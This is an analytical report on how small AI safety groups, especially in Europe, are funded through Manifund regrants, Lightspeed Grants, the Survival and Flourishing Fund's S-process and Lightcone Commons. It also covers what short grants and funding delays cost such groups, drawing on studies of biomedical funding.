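Several regrantors often support the same project, so a group may get more than one grant. Even so, the median project received about $7,500 over the whole cycle. At mid-2025 exchange rates, a grant of $6,500 would cover eleven days of costs for a group that spends €15,000 a month.

The ten grants of $50,000 or more made up 43 per cent of the money, while 17 were for less than $1,000, several of them for conference travel. Typical grant sizes also vary widely between regrantors. Kidd made 38 grants averaging less than $6,000. Joel Becker, then at METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, made 11 averaging about $32,000. It helps a group that needs a month's salaries to know whether a regrantor usually makes small or large grants.

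Regrants are only part of the money that passes through Manifund. The site moved $5.9 million in calendar 2025, of which about $1.1 million came from the new regranting budgets between April and December. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund alone paid out more through the site than those budgets did. By late November 2026, Manifund had sent a total of $18 million to 520 projects, including $5.64 million through regrantors. The average of $41,000 per project funded on Manifund in 2025 is therefore a poor guide to what a regrantor is likely to offer.

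### How much reaches Europe

The dashboard has no column for countries, and few of its project titles mention a place. A recipient's legal address can also be misleading. For example, the American tax filings reproduced in Grantable's *Manifold for Charity Inc* list a fiscal sponsor in Delaware for a $58,900 grant to Apart Research, which runs AI safety hackathons and began in Denmark. The table therefore sorts the 2025 cycle by where each organisation is based or began, if known, and puts the rest in the last row.

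| Country | Projects | Grants | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Forethought, AI Digest, Inspect Evals | 15 | $512,000 | 26% |
| Denmark | Apart Research | 5 | $115,000 | 6% |
| Germany | Safe AI Germany | 1 | $5,000 | under 1% |
| Australia and New Zealand | Lyptus Research, conference travel | 4 | $155,000 | 8% |
| United States, other countries and unknown | 81 projects | 121 | about $1.2M | 60% |

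On this count Europe received about 32 per cent of the money and 14 per cent of the grants. Its share of the money could easily be off by several points. AI Digest, which makes interactive explanations of AI progress, and Apart both work across borders. Without them, the share drops to 21 per cent. A feature film about people gradually losing control to AI received $100,000 but is listed on the dashboard without a location. If its makers are European, the share rises to 37 per cent.

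Forethought accounts for more than half of the European total. Excluding it, Europe's share of the money is about 17 per cent. Very little of the identifiable money went to the continent. Safe AI Germany's $5,000 is the only grant there to a national group like those in Bulgaria or France. European organisations did better in earlier cycles. Apollo Research received $335,000 from three regrantors in 2023, its first year, and SaferAI in Paris received $100,000 in February 2025.

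### Why give the money to people with other jobs?

Manifund bases its case for regranting on what experts learn at work. In 2023 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, was the main backer of a project on how structure forms inside a neural network during training. He had mentored Jesse Hoogland, one of its leaders, so he knew the team far better than a stranger could from an application. Three other regrantors joined him, bringing the total to $143,200. The project became Timaeus, which later raised far larger sums. In *What makes a good "regrant"?*, Hoogland told Jesse Richardson of Manifund that the money let the team start research months sooner.

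Because regrantors already have the money, they can also approach people who have not applied. Becker came across Rob Long, a specialist in AI consciousness, when Long was unsure whether even to ask AI companies for a desk and access to their models. Becker paid him $7,200 for five weeks of research so that he did not have to spend that time applying for jobs. A funder that waits for applications would probably never have heard of the idea, and a large funder would have spent a noticeable fraction of $7,200 investigating it.

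A regrantor can make a grant without anyone else's agreement, subject only to a check by Manifund, which helps when a project looks strange or has a deadline. In 2023 two researchers wanted about $42,000 to prepare a biosecurity proposal for the British government by October. Gavriel Kleinwaks, a regrantor who worked on the same subject, could fund all of it from her own budget. A committee might have judged the proposal equally well but decided too late.

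Manifund also answers the complaint that full-time grantmakers should do this work. It argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional's last $100,000, since most people know of a few excellent opportunities and a professional has usually funded the obvious ones already. This is plausible for a regrantor with an unusual network but weaker for one who moves in the same circles as Coefficient's staff. Nobody has published a comparison of regrantors' grants with those of professionals. About a quarter of the 2025 cycle went to Forethought and Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong. Several regrantors already knew and admired both organisations, so these grants don't appear to be cases of regrantors finding new opportunities.

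The public explanations may help a young group more than the money does. Hoogland believes they helped Timaeus win its later grant from SFF, because other funders could see who was backing the project and why. Open Philanthropy gave Leech's survey $5,000 after one of its staff learned of the proposal from a forum post. Because the endorsements are public, a three-person group in Prague can show a named expert's support to every other funder it approaches, which it couldn't do if the comments were kept in a private file.

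Manifund's most ambitious claim for the programme, a 53-fold return for the first donors to Timaeus, is harder to accept. *When you donate can matter more than where* treats Timaeus as if it were a start-up. It credits Timaeus with 20 per cent of the $160 million that Coefficient later gave to Resolution, the organisation Timaeus merged into, and divides that $32 million by the roughly $600,000 that Timaeus raised in 2023. Manifund concludes that its own $143,000 is now worth $7.6 million, more than all the regranting budgets to date. But the calculation counts money from another funder as if it were an outcome, and the 20 per cent is a guess. Manifund also chose Timaeus for the exercise after it had succeeded, so the 53-fold return is a poor guide to the typical regrant.

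### The costs of relying on one person

Manifund would like regrantors to spend at least five hours a month on regranting, or about 60 hours a year. A regrantor with a budget of $100,000 who makes grants of average size would have roughly eight hours for each grant, including finding it and writing it up. Some regrantors surely work faster because they know the people involved, but they are still more likely than a specialist to miss a flaw in the budget or a problem with the founder.

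Becker describes a partial safeguard in *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*. He examined his reasoning more carefully than he did with his own donations, partly because the sums were larger, but mainly because he felt responsible for the results and did not want to look foolish in front of his peers. Publicity can have that effect on a regrantor whose colleagues read the site. It also gives regrantors a reason to avoid projects that could embarrass them, including some of the speculative ones that regranting is supposed to fund.

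Regranting relies on close contacts, which also create conflicts of interest. In 2023 Hubinger and another Anthropic employee, Tristan Hume, both directed money to MATS, whose graduates often join Anthropic. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, gave $250,000 to a magazine the centre was launching and became its editor-in-chief. Manifund allows regrantors to fund projects they advise, subject to a stricter check, but generally does not let them pay their own salaries.

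The links reach Europe as well. When Kidd funded a study of the impact of AI safety organisations, he noted that he ran MATS, sat on the board of LISA in London and advised other groups. He funded only part of the study, to leave room for other donors and to reduce his conflict of interest. Such disclosures let readers discount a recommendation, but they don't help rival groups whose founders have no friends among the regrantors.

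That last problem is the most serious for small European groups. Manifund takes open proposals, but it found in its review of 2023 that regrantors generally preferred to fund projects they had started or discovered themselves. A founder in London may meet regrantors such as Nanda or Apollo's head, Marius Hobbhahn, at an event, while an organiser in Sofia probably has to write to them without an introduction.

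When several regrantors do know a group, they may each wait for someone else to pay. Chen recalls a "regrantor game of chicken" over Timaeus and Apollo, when everyone thought the organisations were obviously good but nobody was sure whose budget should fund them. Regrantors who let a colleague pay keep more money for other projects, so it is reasonable for each of them to wait, even though the delay is bad for the group.

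### What Manifund thinks went wrong

In its review of 2023, Manifund rated its large regrantors 7 out of 10 and its small regrantors 8. The five large regrantors, who had $400,000 each, were distinguished and therefore busy, and all but Hubinger did less than Manifund had hoped. Together the five started five grants and contributed to 15, while the eleven small regrantors started 11 and contributed to 41. Manifund concluded that $400,000 was too little to get people this busy to set aside much time for finding projects.

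The large regrantors still had much of their money unspent in the last weeks of the year. Three of them then hurried to use it, and together they recommended more funding than Manifund could provide. Manifund had to reject two grants it would otherwise have approved, and apologised to both intended recipients for raising their hopes. A founder who hires someone because of a regrantor's promise, before Manifund has approved the grant, risks not getting the money.

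Some regrantors appear to have been inactive after 2023 as well. Lisa Thiergart, Aidan O'Gara and Tamay Besiroglu were among the first ten regrantors announced for 2025, but none of them appears among the 146 grants in that cycle. Manifund had chosen O'Gara, who worked at Longview, partly because Longview rarely considered grants below $200,000 and a personal budget would let him make smaller ones. This was a good reason to choose him, but the dashboard shows no grants from that budget.

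The review of 2023 describes two other disappointments. Manifund had hoped that good grants would attract donations to the regrantors' budgets, but individual donors preferred to pick projects themselves. It had also expected regrantors to advise the people they funded, but after most payments the two had little contact. By 2025 Manifund was again advertising introductions and mentorship as benefits of the programme. A group may well get this help from a committed regrantor, but it should ask what that person has time for.

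In his later review, Richardson discusses three large grants that he thought fitted the programme poorly. One was Hendrycks's grant to his own centre's magazine. Another was $200,000 from the investor Leopold Aschenbrenner to Epoch AI, a research organisation, for a test of AI models. The public proposal gave very few details of the test, Epoch already had money from Open Philanthropy and SFF, and Richardson worried that the test might help companies make AI more capable.

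The third was $100,000 to SaferAI from Adam Gleave, the head of the research organisation FAR.AI. Richardson respected SaferAI's work but feared that its inexperienced leaders were hiring too fast, and he noted that it already had several funders. Gleave defended the grant by saying that SaferAI was one of very few policy groups to have made any progress in the European Union and could not take Open Philanthropy's money. Gleave's case looks stronger on whether the regrant made a difference, because a Paris policy group that cannot get money from the largest funder has far fewer ways to replace $100,000 than an American group that can. That does not settle Richardson's concern about management, though he admitted that he knew the team only from what others had written.

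In the three cases, Chen saw a pattern of a single, very busy regrantor making a large grant to an established organisation that already had plenty of money. He called these features warning signs rather than rules, since a well-run organisation can sometimes use an extra dollar better than a new organisation can. If future regrantors heed these signs, small European groups should benefit at the start but find regrants harder to get once they have a few employees and a second funder.

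### Plans for 2026

Manifund set a fundraising minimum of $2 million and a target of $5 million for regranting in 2026. The minimum would pay for a programme much like that of 2025, with 10 to 15 regrantors starting on $100,000 each. With $5 million, Manifund would give 15 proven regrantors $200,000 each and 20 newer ones $50,000 each, and keep the rest for those who did well. It has not announced reaching either figure. Manifund's *Who we'd like as regrantors*, published after the appeal, still described what it would do "if" it raised $2 million. The 1 November edition of its funder bulletin reports $7.05 million through the whole site in the first ten months of 2026, but gives no separate total for regranting.

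*Who we'd like as regrantors* lists 34 people. Many had agreed to take part, and Manifund had yet to hear from others. Five work at Anthropic, in roles from alignment research to chief of staff, in addition to Becker, who has moved there from METR. Manifund admits that the list needs more people with networks in other countries, fields and age groups. It names one person in that category, a student on leave to work at Constellation, an AI safety research centre in Berkeley.

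Manifund has also relaxed its earlier preference for regrantors without easy access to other money. It now welcomes staff from Coefficient, Longview and Macroscopic, who sometimes meet projects that are too small or too odd for their employers. These staff would bring more experience, but a group that all three funders have overlooked would gain more from a regrantor who knew Warsaw or Lisbon.

The largest change is that Manifund now invites people with at least $50,000 to give to become self-funded regrantors. It particularly wants employees of AI companies to fund part of their own budgets, because many of its best regrantors have worked at these companies and, it reasons, now have their own money to give. Manifund says that the donor makes the decisions while it handles the agreements, payments and fiscal sponsorship. Donors can also lend or invest, and any repayment goes back into their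 account for the next project. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund has used this option to lend $400,000 to the research lab Ink & Switch, which wanted relief from constantly having to manage its cash flow.

The Falcon Fund is easier to approach for a group that needs money before any of these plans mature. Marcus Abramovitch, a regrantor since 2023, has led it on Manifund since April 2026. In September he renewed its open call with $500,000 to spend, mostly in grants of $25,000 to $150,000, and promised decisions in about a week. Even a $25,000 grant is nearly four times the median regrant of the 2025 cycle. By September the fund had made five grants totalling $140,000, and by 1 November its page listed 17 proposals.

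## How did Lightspeed Grants divide its money, and what followed it?

Manifund's regrantors waited for one another to pay. Oliver Habryka, the head of Lightcone Infrastructure, had seen larger funders do the same during more than five years of grantmaking for the LTFF and SFF, and called it "donor-chicken". In June 2023 he opened a grant round, Lightspeed Grants, in which evaluators would state what they wanted to fund before anyone paid, and software would divide the cost.

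The round had a budget of $5 million, with Jaan Tallinn as the main donor. Groups and individuals could ask for between $5,000 and $5 million, using a form that Habryka wanted them to finish in one or two hours. Lightcone held weekly online sessions for people who might otherwise put the form off or spend days on it. Applications closed on 6 July, and Lightcone promised answers within 30 to 60 days, around the start of August. Hack Club Bank acted as fiscal sponsor for applicants who needed one.

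Applicants who could not wait that long could opt in to **venture grants** and get an answer within 14 days. A single approver could make a venture grant before the round had finished. Lightspeed borrowed these approvers and their budgets from SFF, which calls such payments **speculation grants**. Lightcone planned to judge the venture grants as part of the round, and to raise or cut each approver's budget according to how much good their grants seemed to have done.

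### How the software splits the bill

Lightspeed had about five evaluators, who each drew a curve for every applicant they liked, showing how much good another dollar would do at each level of funding. The curve usually fell, since a group's first $60,000 might pay its only researcher and the next $60,000 might go on things it could manage without. Software then allocated each evaluator's budget, giving each dollar to the applicant for which that evaluator's curves showed it would do the most good, until the money ran out. Donors rated the evaluators in a similar way, and those ratings determined how much each evaluator had to distribute.

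SFF had used this method, the **S-process**, since at least 2021. The name is short for "simulation process", because donors and evaluators can simulate many ways of delegating the money before committing any.

The software also has to handle cases where evaluators choose the same group. Suppose evaluators X and Y have $100,000 each, and both would give $60,000 to group A. X would give the remaining $40,000 to group B, and Y would give theirs to group C. If the software added these amounts up, A would get $120,000, twice what either evaluator thinks it should have. Instead, A gets $60,000, half from each evaluator, and X and Y each get $30,000 back.

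The evaluators spend the refund on their next choice. If both choose group D, their choices overlap again, so D gets $30,000 and each evaluator has $15,000 left. X gives that to B and Y gives it to C. Their choices no longer overlap, so the calculation stops.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C | Group D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X pays | $30,000 | $55,000 | $0 | $15,000 | $100,000 |
| Y pays | $30,000 | $0 | $55,000 | $15,000 | $100,000 |
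| Group receives | $60,000 | $55,000 | $55,000 | $30,000 | $200,000 |

If Y wanted A to have only $20,000, X and Y would share the first $20,000 and X would pay the other $40,000 alone. A would still receive $60,000, whereas averaging the two opinions would give it $40,000. The size of an award therefore depends on the evaluator who wants to give the group the most, provided that person's budget is large enough. The design is deliberate, and it helps unusual young groups, which are more likely to have one strong supporter than general approval.

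The method keeps two donors from paying for the same thing, and keeps a project from going unfunded because each donor assumed that another would pay. It doesn't remove the temptation to hold back. If X guesses that Y will fund A anyway, X can leave A off the list, let Y pay the full $60,000 and keep $30,000 for other projects. The S-process therefore depends on evaluators being honest about what they value. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, credits SFF in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* with unusual success in getting evaluators not to game the system and in shutting out those who try. He has been an SFF evaluator several times, so he knows the process well but has a stake in its reputation.

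### What the 2023 round paid

Lightspeed recommended $9.62 million in grants, almost twice its announced budget, according to results the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) published with its own. SFF ran a round at the same time with different evaluators and recommended another $9.16 million. Jaan Tallinn was the largest donor to both rounds and their applicants were similar, so Lightspeed set its amounts first and SFF took them into account.

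The published table lists 95 Lightspeed awards, from $1,000 to $493,000. The median was $54,900, more than eight times the median regrant in Manifund's 2025 cycle.

Lightspeed paid its grants in two tranches. The first totalled about $5.67 million, close to the original budget, and the second about $3.95 million. Twenty-seven of the 95 recipients got nothing in the first tranche. Habryka wrote in a later forum thread, *I’m interested to know why we haven’t seen Lightspeed Grants again?*, that more money arrived after the decisions and Lightcone reversed some of its rejections, which probably explains most of these cases.

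The European recipients included the following.

| Group | First tranche | Second tranche | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS London | $185,300 | $97,000 | $282,300 |
| Apollo Research, London | $239,500 | $37,669 | $277,169 |
| ACS, Prague | $185,500 | $46,000 | $231,500 |
| Epistea, Prague | $40,000 | $189,000 | $229,000 |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience, London | $226,500 | $0 | $226,500 |
| ENAIS | $55,000 | $0 | $55,000 |
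| PauseAI, Utrecht | $20,000 | $0 | $20,000 |
| EffiSciences, France | $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 |
| AI Safety Aachen, Germany | $0 | $3,000 | $3,000 |

These nine received 14 per cent of the total. Europe's share was higher, because the table gives no country for the many awards to individuals. An entry for $325,800, labelled "Campos Safer AI Project", is almost certainly for SaferAI, which Siméon Campos founded. If so, a new policy group in Paris received more than any group in the table above. AI Safety Aachen received $3,000, the kind of small grant that Coefficient's process could hardly handle.

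In SFF's original table, the figure in brackets after a Lightspeed award is the first tranche of the total given before it, so adding the two counts the tranche twice. In the summary above the table, the symbol that marks those brackets instead marks Lightspeed money that earlier speculation grants had absorbed.

Earlier speculation grants absorbed all or part of four Lightspeed awards, about $451,000 of the $9.62 million. Wytham Abbey, a conference venue near Oxford, already had a speculation grant of $275,000 when Lightspeed recommended $76,000. Because the earlier grant was larger, the venue received nothing further, and its total stayed at $275,000. Orthogonal, a research group, also had a $275,000 speculation grant, but that grant absorbed only the $55,000 second tranche of its $493,000 Lightspeed award. Orthogonal kept the first tranche of $438,000 and received $713,000 in all. The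 recipients of the other 91 awards could expect the full Lightspeed amount.

### Was it fast, and why was there no second round?

Participants remember the speed differently. One wrote in the forum thread that decisions took much longer than expected, though they were still fairly quick and Lightcone communicated well. Habryka replied that everyone heard within two weeks whether they would get a speculation grant, and that the main decisions went out at the deadline or perhaps a week or two later. Both accounts could be right, because someone whom Lightcone first rejected and later funded would have waited well beyond the deadline even if the first answer came on time. The table gives no payment dates, so the evidence that the 14-day promise was kept is Habryka's memory.

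The same participant doubted that the S-process suited a fast fund, since one missing input can hold up the calculation. The criticism is fair for the main round, which can't finish until its last evaluator does, but not for venture grants, which need only one person's decision.

Lightcone never held a second Lightspeed round, which Habryka attributed to a lack of money to run one. In the first round, five evaluators had each received $20,000, and the work had taken about eight months of staff time, much of it his own. He thought further rounds would need about $500,000 a year, but Open Philanthropy would support only Lightcone's work on LessWrong, and soon stopped supporting that too. FTX was also suing Lightcone, which left it poorly placed to distribute millions of dollars.

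Half a million dollars is about 5 per cent of what Lightspeed gave away, which is roughly the rate an ordinary fiscal sponsor charges. Lightspeed seems to have ended because nobody had arranged for donors to pay that 5 per cent.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund since 2023

SFF continued to use the S-process. Its speculation grants still provide early money, usually within a month of approval, but an application now also needs one to be guaranteed a place in the main round. Evaluators can admit an application without one but rarely do, and more than 95 per cent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one. The people who approve these grants, whom SFF calls speculators, therefore largely decide which applications are evaluated.

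The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) also split its evaluators into panels. Its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists a Main Track; a Freedom Track, concerned with AI and concentrations of power; and a Fairness Track, concerned with people whom AI might leave behind. The 2025 round kept these tracks, with six evaluators on the Main Track and three on each of the others.

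The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)'s *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) gives a total of $34.33 million, above the planned $10 million to $20 million. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) puts the AI share at about $29 million. European groups did well, but some of their money came as a **matching pledge**, a new condition under which SFF pays only if the group raises money elsewhere by a set date. The group chooses the matching rate. At a rate of 1.5, for example, SFF adds $1.50 to every dollar from another donor, up to the amount of the pledge.

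| Group | Total award | Speculation grant | Matching pledge | Outside money needed to claim it all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | $756,000 | $60,000 | $696,000 | $2,784,000 |
| ACS, Prague | $706,000 | $30,000 | $306,000 | $204,000 |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience, London | $565,000 | $40,000 | $38,000 | $38,000 |
| Simon Institute, Geneva | $400,000 | $30,000 | none | none |
| SaferAI, Paris | $311,000 | $90,000 | $111,000 | $111,000 |
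| Legal Safety Lab, Netherlands | $101,000 | $30,000 | none | none |
| Catalyze Impact | $74,000 | $40,000 | none | none |

The totals therefore overstate what some groups could count on. ACS was sure of $400,000 and had until the end of 2025 to raise the $204,000 it needed to receive the rest. All of GovAI's award beyond its speculation grant depended on outside donations. SFF intends matching pledges to encourage other donors and make groups less dependent on it, and its software gives applicants who accept them a better score. A well-known organisation can probably meet the condition with donations it expected anyway, in which case the pledge attracts little new money. A group with only two or three possible donors takes a risk in return for the better score.

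The speculation grants were small compared with the final awards. ACS's $30,000 was 4 per cent of its total and, at mid-2025 exchange rates, would fund a group spending €15,000 a month for less than two months. An S-process round takes six to eight months, so even a successful applicant needs another source of money for most of the wait.

The 2025 results also show how much a group's funding can depend on a few evaluators. The Freedom Track supplied $689,000 of ACS's $706,000 and $307,000 of SaferAI's $311,000. The Main Track gave ACS the other $17,000 and gave SaferAI nothing. The Simon Institute's $400,000 came entirely from the Main Track. SFF also distributed $3.58 million through a simulated evaluator that averaged everyone's opinions. GovAI, by then well established, received $431,000 of that money, and the other six groups in the table received none of it.

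These six would probably have done much worse under a process based on average opinion. But relying on one or two enthusiastic evaluators makes renewal uncertain, because evaluators change from round to round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund requires a new application each time and warns that past support doesn't guarantee more.

For 2026, SFF planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million, including smaller rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement. With Moskovitz's contribution, the main round alone later recommended about $63 million. Groups had to apply by 22 April for recommendations expected in September. Unlike Lightspeed, SFF does not find sponsors for applicants. A nonprofit needs charitable status or a fiscal sponsor, and an independent researcher must have an agreement with a sponsor before applying. Companies in Britain are eligible on the usual terms,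 but those elsewhere in Europe may have to accept stricter conditions, such as commitments to open-source development.

### Lightcone Commons

Habryka returned to the idea behind Lightspeed in the summer of 2026. *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) announced a platform that would distribute about $20 million in its first round and hold a new round every three months. Tallinn offered $10 million if other donors matched it, and Moskovitz offered about $5 million. The LTFF, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund and two anonymous donors promised most of the rest. The provisional pledges came to roughly $24 million, about three-fifths of it from Tallinn and Moskovitz.

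This time the donors also cover the running costs. They pay 5 per cent on top of their grants, with 3 per cent going to Lightcone and 2 per cent to the evaluators who recommended the grants. On $80 million of grants a year, Lightcone would receive $2.4 million, nearly five times what Habryka had thought he needed to keep Lightspeed going. Large donors get a discount, so the actual amount would be lower.

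Paying evaluators a percentage has a drawback for small groups. An evaluator earns $20,000 for directing $1 million, whether it goes to one organisation or twenty, but evaluating twenty takes far more reading. Lightcone said in its announcement that many of the most effective grants are small, and evaluators who agree may do the extra work even though the fee gives them no financial reason to.

When several donors want to fund the same group, the new software splits the grant in proportion to their budgets. Suppose donor X has $150,000, donor Y has $50,000, and both want group A to receive $60,000. With equal shares, Y would give $30,000, more than half of its budget. On Lightcone Commons, X pays $45,000 and Y pays $15,000. This makes it easier for a small donor to support the same groups as a very rich one. No donor can block another's grant, and any donor who fails to pay within two months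 of the final agreement cannot join later rounds.

Lightcone Commons has also dropped several of SFF's rules. Applicants do not need a speculation grant, and matching pledges earn no special credit. Evaluators do not have to attend meetings or look at every application, whereas SFF expects every evaluator to skim all the eligible applications, and at least one investigates each of them. A group in Sofia can therefore enter the Lightcone round without first persuading a speculator, but an evaluator may never open its proposal. Lightcone's staff read every application first and give it one to five stars. One reader of the announcement asked whether those ratings would end up guiding the funding, which they very well could, since thousands of applications are expected.

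The form has four sections, which applicants can edit after submitting. Lightcone also imported recent applications from Manifund and the LTFF, so some groups entered without filling in another form. Applicants can come from almost any country, though Habryka considered payments to Russia and India close to impossible. Individuals whose work qualifies as charitable get fiscal sponsorship. Some donors also sponsor their own application pages. Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*, for example, is sponsored by the research organisation Ought, and applications submitted there also enter the general round.

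Venture grants have returned as **direct grants**. A donor gives someone a budget to spend right away, and the next round can refund it. If that person pays a group $10,000 in September and the round later awards the group $40,000, $10,000 of the award goes back into the budget and the group receives the other $30,000. The person's only risk is that the round will turn the group down. Habryka hopes that direct grants will eventually get most successful applicants part of their money within one or two weeks, but he expected few such grants in the first round.

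Without one, applicants wait longer. Applications for the first round closed on 23 August 2026, with recommendations due on 23 October and payment within another month, or somewhat later outside the United States. Under the published timetable, a group that applied on 24 August would wait five months, until about 23 January 2027. When a reader complained that this was slower than other large funders, Habryka replied that only the first round needed such an early deadline. He expected later decisions to take about two months on average, then two to three weeks once Lightcone moved to monthly rounds, perhaps in early 2027.

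By mid-November Lightcone Commons had decided the first round's grants and published a report on them, so the decisions came at most about three weeks late. The round also seems to have been larger than planned. In its 1 November bulletin, Manifund expected the platform to give $45 million in 2026, and only one round was due to finish that year.

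## What do short runways and project grants cost, and what do they buy?

Slow funding decisions do the most harm to groups that are short of money when they apply, as groups on one-year grants usually are.

A four-person group that spends €30,000 a month can run for 12 months on a €360,000 grant. If its staff must get two months' notice, the director has to know by the end of month 10 whether the grant will be renewed, so that there is enough money to pay people through their notice. If the funder takes four months to decide, the application has to go in by the end of month 6, and if the application takes a month to write, the director has to start it by the end of month 5. The case for a second year therefore rests on five months of results, and a new group will have spent some of those months hiring.

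With €720,000 for 24 months, the same director would start writing at the end of month 17 and have more than three times as much to show.

| | 12-month grant | 24-month grant |
|---|---|---|
| Director starts writing | end of month 5 | end of month 17 |
| Application goes in | end of month 6 | end of month 18 |
| Funder decides | end of month 10 | end of month 22 |
| Money runs out | end of month 12 | end of month 24 |
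| Funder decides, if two months late | end of month 12 | end of month 24 |
| Latest start that allows for this delay | end of month 3 | end of month 15 |

If the funder takes six months instead of four, perhaps because it is waiting to see what other donors do, the answer comes on the day the money runs out with either grant. Two months before that, the director has €60,000 left and must decide whether to give staff notice. Giving notice keeps the group solvent, but the staff will look for other jobs and may be gone by the time the funder says yes. If the director keeps everyone on and the funder says no, the group owes up to €60,000 in notice pay with nothing in the bank. Even if the funder says yes, the group may be without money for a while, because foreign grantees often wait weeks for payment.

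The delay does as much harm at the end of a two-year grant, but the risk occurs half as often and is easier to prepare for. To make the money last two extra months, the group would have to spend 14 per cent less from the start under the one-year grant, which is more than half the cost of one person, or 8 per cent less under the two-year grant. It could also apply two months earlier, but would then have three months of results instead of five under the one-year grant, and 15 instead of 17 under the two-year grant.

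A longer grant also leaves time for a second application if the first is refused. In its governance call, Coefficient told small projects to try other funders first. If the invented group waited for one refusal before starting the next application, it would need another five months. Under the one-year grant, the director would then have to begin the first application on the day the grant started. An S-process round that takes eight months would require the director to start writing almost as early, at the end of month 1.

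### Hiring and keeping staff

A director with a year's money can't honestly promise anyone a permanent job. If recruitment takes three months, the new researcher gets a nine-month contract, and two months into it the director is already applying for the money to extend it. A recent graduate may accept that, but someone with a secure job and a family has much more to lose. When Habryka announced Lightspeed Grants, he listed some earlier grants by other funds that he thought particularly good, including $200,000 to pay three people for four months to build a forecasting platform and $82,000 for a year's salary for Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Founders often accept such terms to work on their own idea, but it is hard to hire employees on them.

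The best measurements of how late money affects staff come from American biomedicine. In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024) studied laboratories funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research. The standard NIH grant, called an R01, usually runs for four or five years. The researchers looked only at R01s that were eventually renewed, so every laboratory in the study did get its money. About a fifth of the grants had a gap of more than 30 days before renewal, and half of those gaps lasted about three months or longer. The researchers used tax records to compare what happened to people in laboratories with a gap and people in similar laboratories whose money came on time.

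About 4,200 people worked in the 600 laboratories that had only one R01. After a funding gap, they were 3 percentage points more likely to have no job in the United States, an increase of about 40 per cent. Roughly half of those who dropped out of US employment seem to have left the country. Those who kept working in the United States earned 20 per cent less than their peers in laboratories without a gap. Graduate students and postdoctoral researchers did worst. Their chance of having no US job rose by 6.1 percentage points, while professors' employment did not change.

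In laboratories of about eight people, three points means one extra person without an American job for every four laboratories with a funding gap. This figure doesn't count technicians who move to another university or a company, though their laboratory loses them too. One laboratory head told the researchers that a technician had started a new job by the time the money was secure. At another university, the union contract required six months' warning if a grant was still uncertain, so people could learn that their jobs were at risk long before anyone knew the outcome.

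Gaps of more than 90 days did no more damage than shorter ones. Staff don't know at the start how long a gap will last, so they have reason to look for work at once. The universities seem to have been unable to cover even short gaps. The laboratory heads expected any bridge funding to be too small to save jobs, and a grants administrator said universities were more likely to give it for equipment than for salaries. This suggests emergency money helps a small group much more if it arrives before the gap begins than two months into it.

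Like small AI safety groups, these laboratories have a handful of staff, one main grant and a budget that goes almost entirely on pay. In a typical month, the median laboratory with one R01 spent $13,900 on staff and $900 on suppliers. The AI safety groups are probably worse off in two respects. A professor whose grant is late usually still has a university post, whereas the director of a four-person nonprofit depends on the grant as much as its most junior researcher does. The groups also have to renew their funding every year, while an R01 lasts four or five years.

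The effect on the staff themselves may be milder. Someone who can test AI models or write machine-learning software can often find a better-paid job at a company, so a late grant is less likely to end their career or reduce their earnings, though the group still loses them. I expect late money to cause departures in small AI safety groups too, but we can't use the 3-point figure to estimate how many.

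### The time that applications take

Each application takes hours or days. American professors, who face a much more demanding application system, spend about 9 per cent of their working time raising money, or about four and a half hours a week, according to the survey used in *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Myers and Tham, 2023). In a four-person group, the director does most of the fundraising, and is often also the best researcher and the only manager.

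Waiting for grant decisions probably harms small organisations more than writing applications does. Habryka argued in his Lightspeed announcement that uncertainty about funding affects an organisation's whole strategy and makes small experiments much more expensive. Suppose a training group wants to spend €5,000 on a weekend course to see whether anyone comes. If it has to apply for the money, it may wait three months to run the course, then apply again and wait another three before it can build on a good result. With general support, it could run the course next month and repeat it the month after.

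### Work that shows results quickly

After five months, a bootcamp can show a funder how many people finished and what they built. A team working on alignment theory may have half a paper. If both have to apply for renewal at that point, the theorists have a reason to choose a smaller problem they can finish in time.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, tested whether more patient funding leads to different science. They followed 73 biomedical researchers whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large private research funder, had appointed between 1993 and 1995. HHMI usually appointed people for five years and renewed them at least once. They could change projects freely, the first review was lenient, and anyone HHMI dropped got two more years of money. The comparison group was 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and depended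 mainly on NIH grants for specific projects. The economists removed researchers with no good match in the other group and weighted the rest to make the groups as similar as possible.

By the study's preferred estimates, an HHMI appointment increased a scientist's output of papers by 39 per cent and nearly doubled the number among the most-cited 1 per cent. HHMI scientists also published 35 per cent more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment, as one would expect if they were taking more risks. Their output was similar to the comparison group's for about three years and began to diverge only after four or five. A funder who judged these scientists after five months, or even 17, would have seen no benefit.

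The HHMI study is the strongest evidence for long, flexible grants, but it is hard to apply to a new group of five. HHMI chose scientists who were already exceptional, and gave them generous budgets and expert feedback as well as time. The study can't separate the effect of longer funding from the effects of these other advantages, and HHMI's scientists published no more papers per dollar than NIH grantees. The results favour long general support for a team that has already done excellent work, but they are much weaker evidence on whether two years would be better than one for a team with no track record.

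Myers and Tham tried to isolate the effect of length by asking 4,175 American professors to imagine a grant with a randomly chosen size, from $100,000 to $2 million, and length, from two to ten years. The professors then chose the two most important changes it would let them make. An average of 36 per cent chose working faster, and doubling a grant's length reduced that share by about 4 percentage points. Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks, but had no such effect on professors overall. Changing length or size by 15 to 30 per cent, as funders might realistically do, had effects of only 1 or 2 points.

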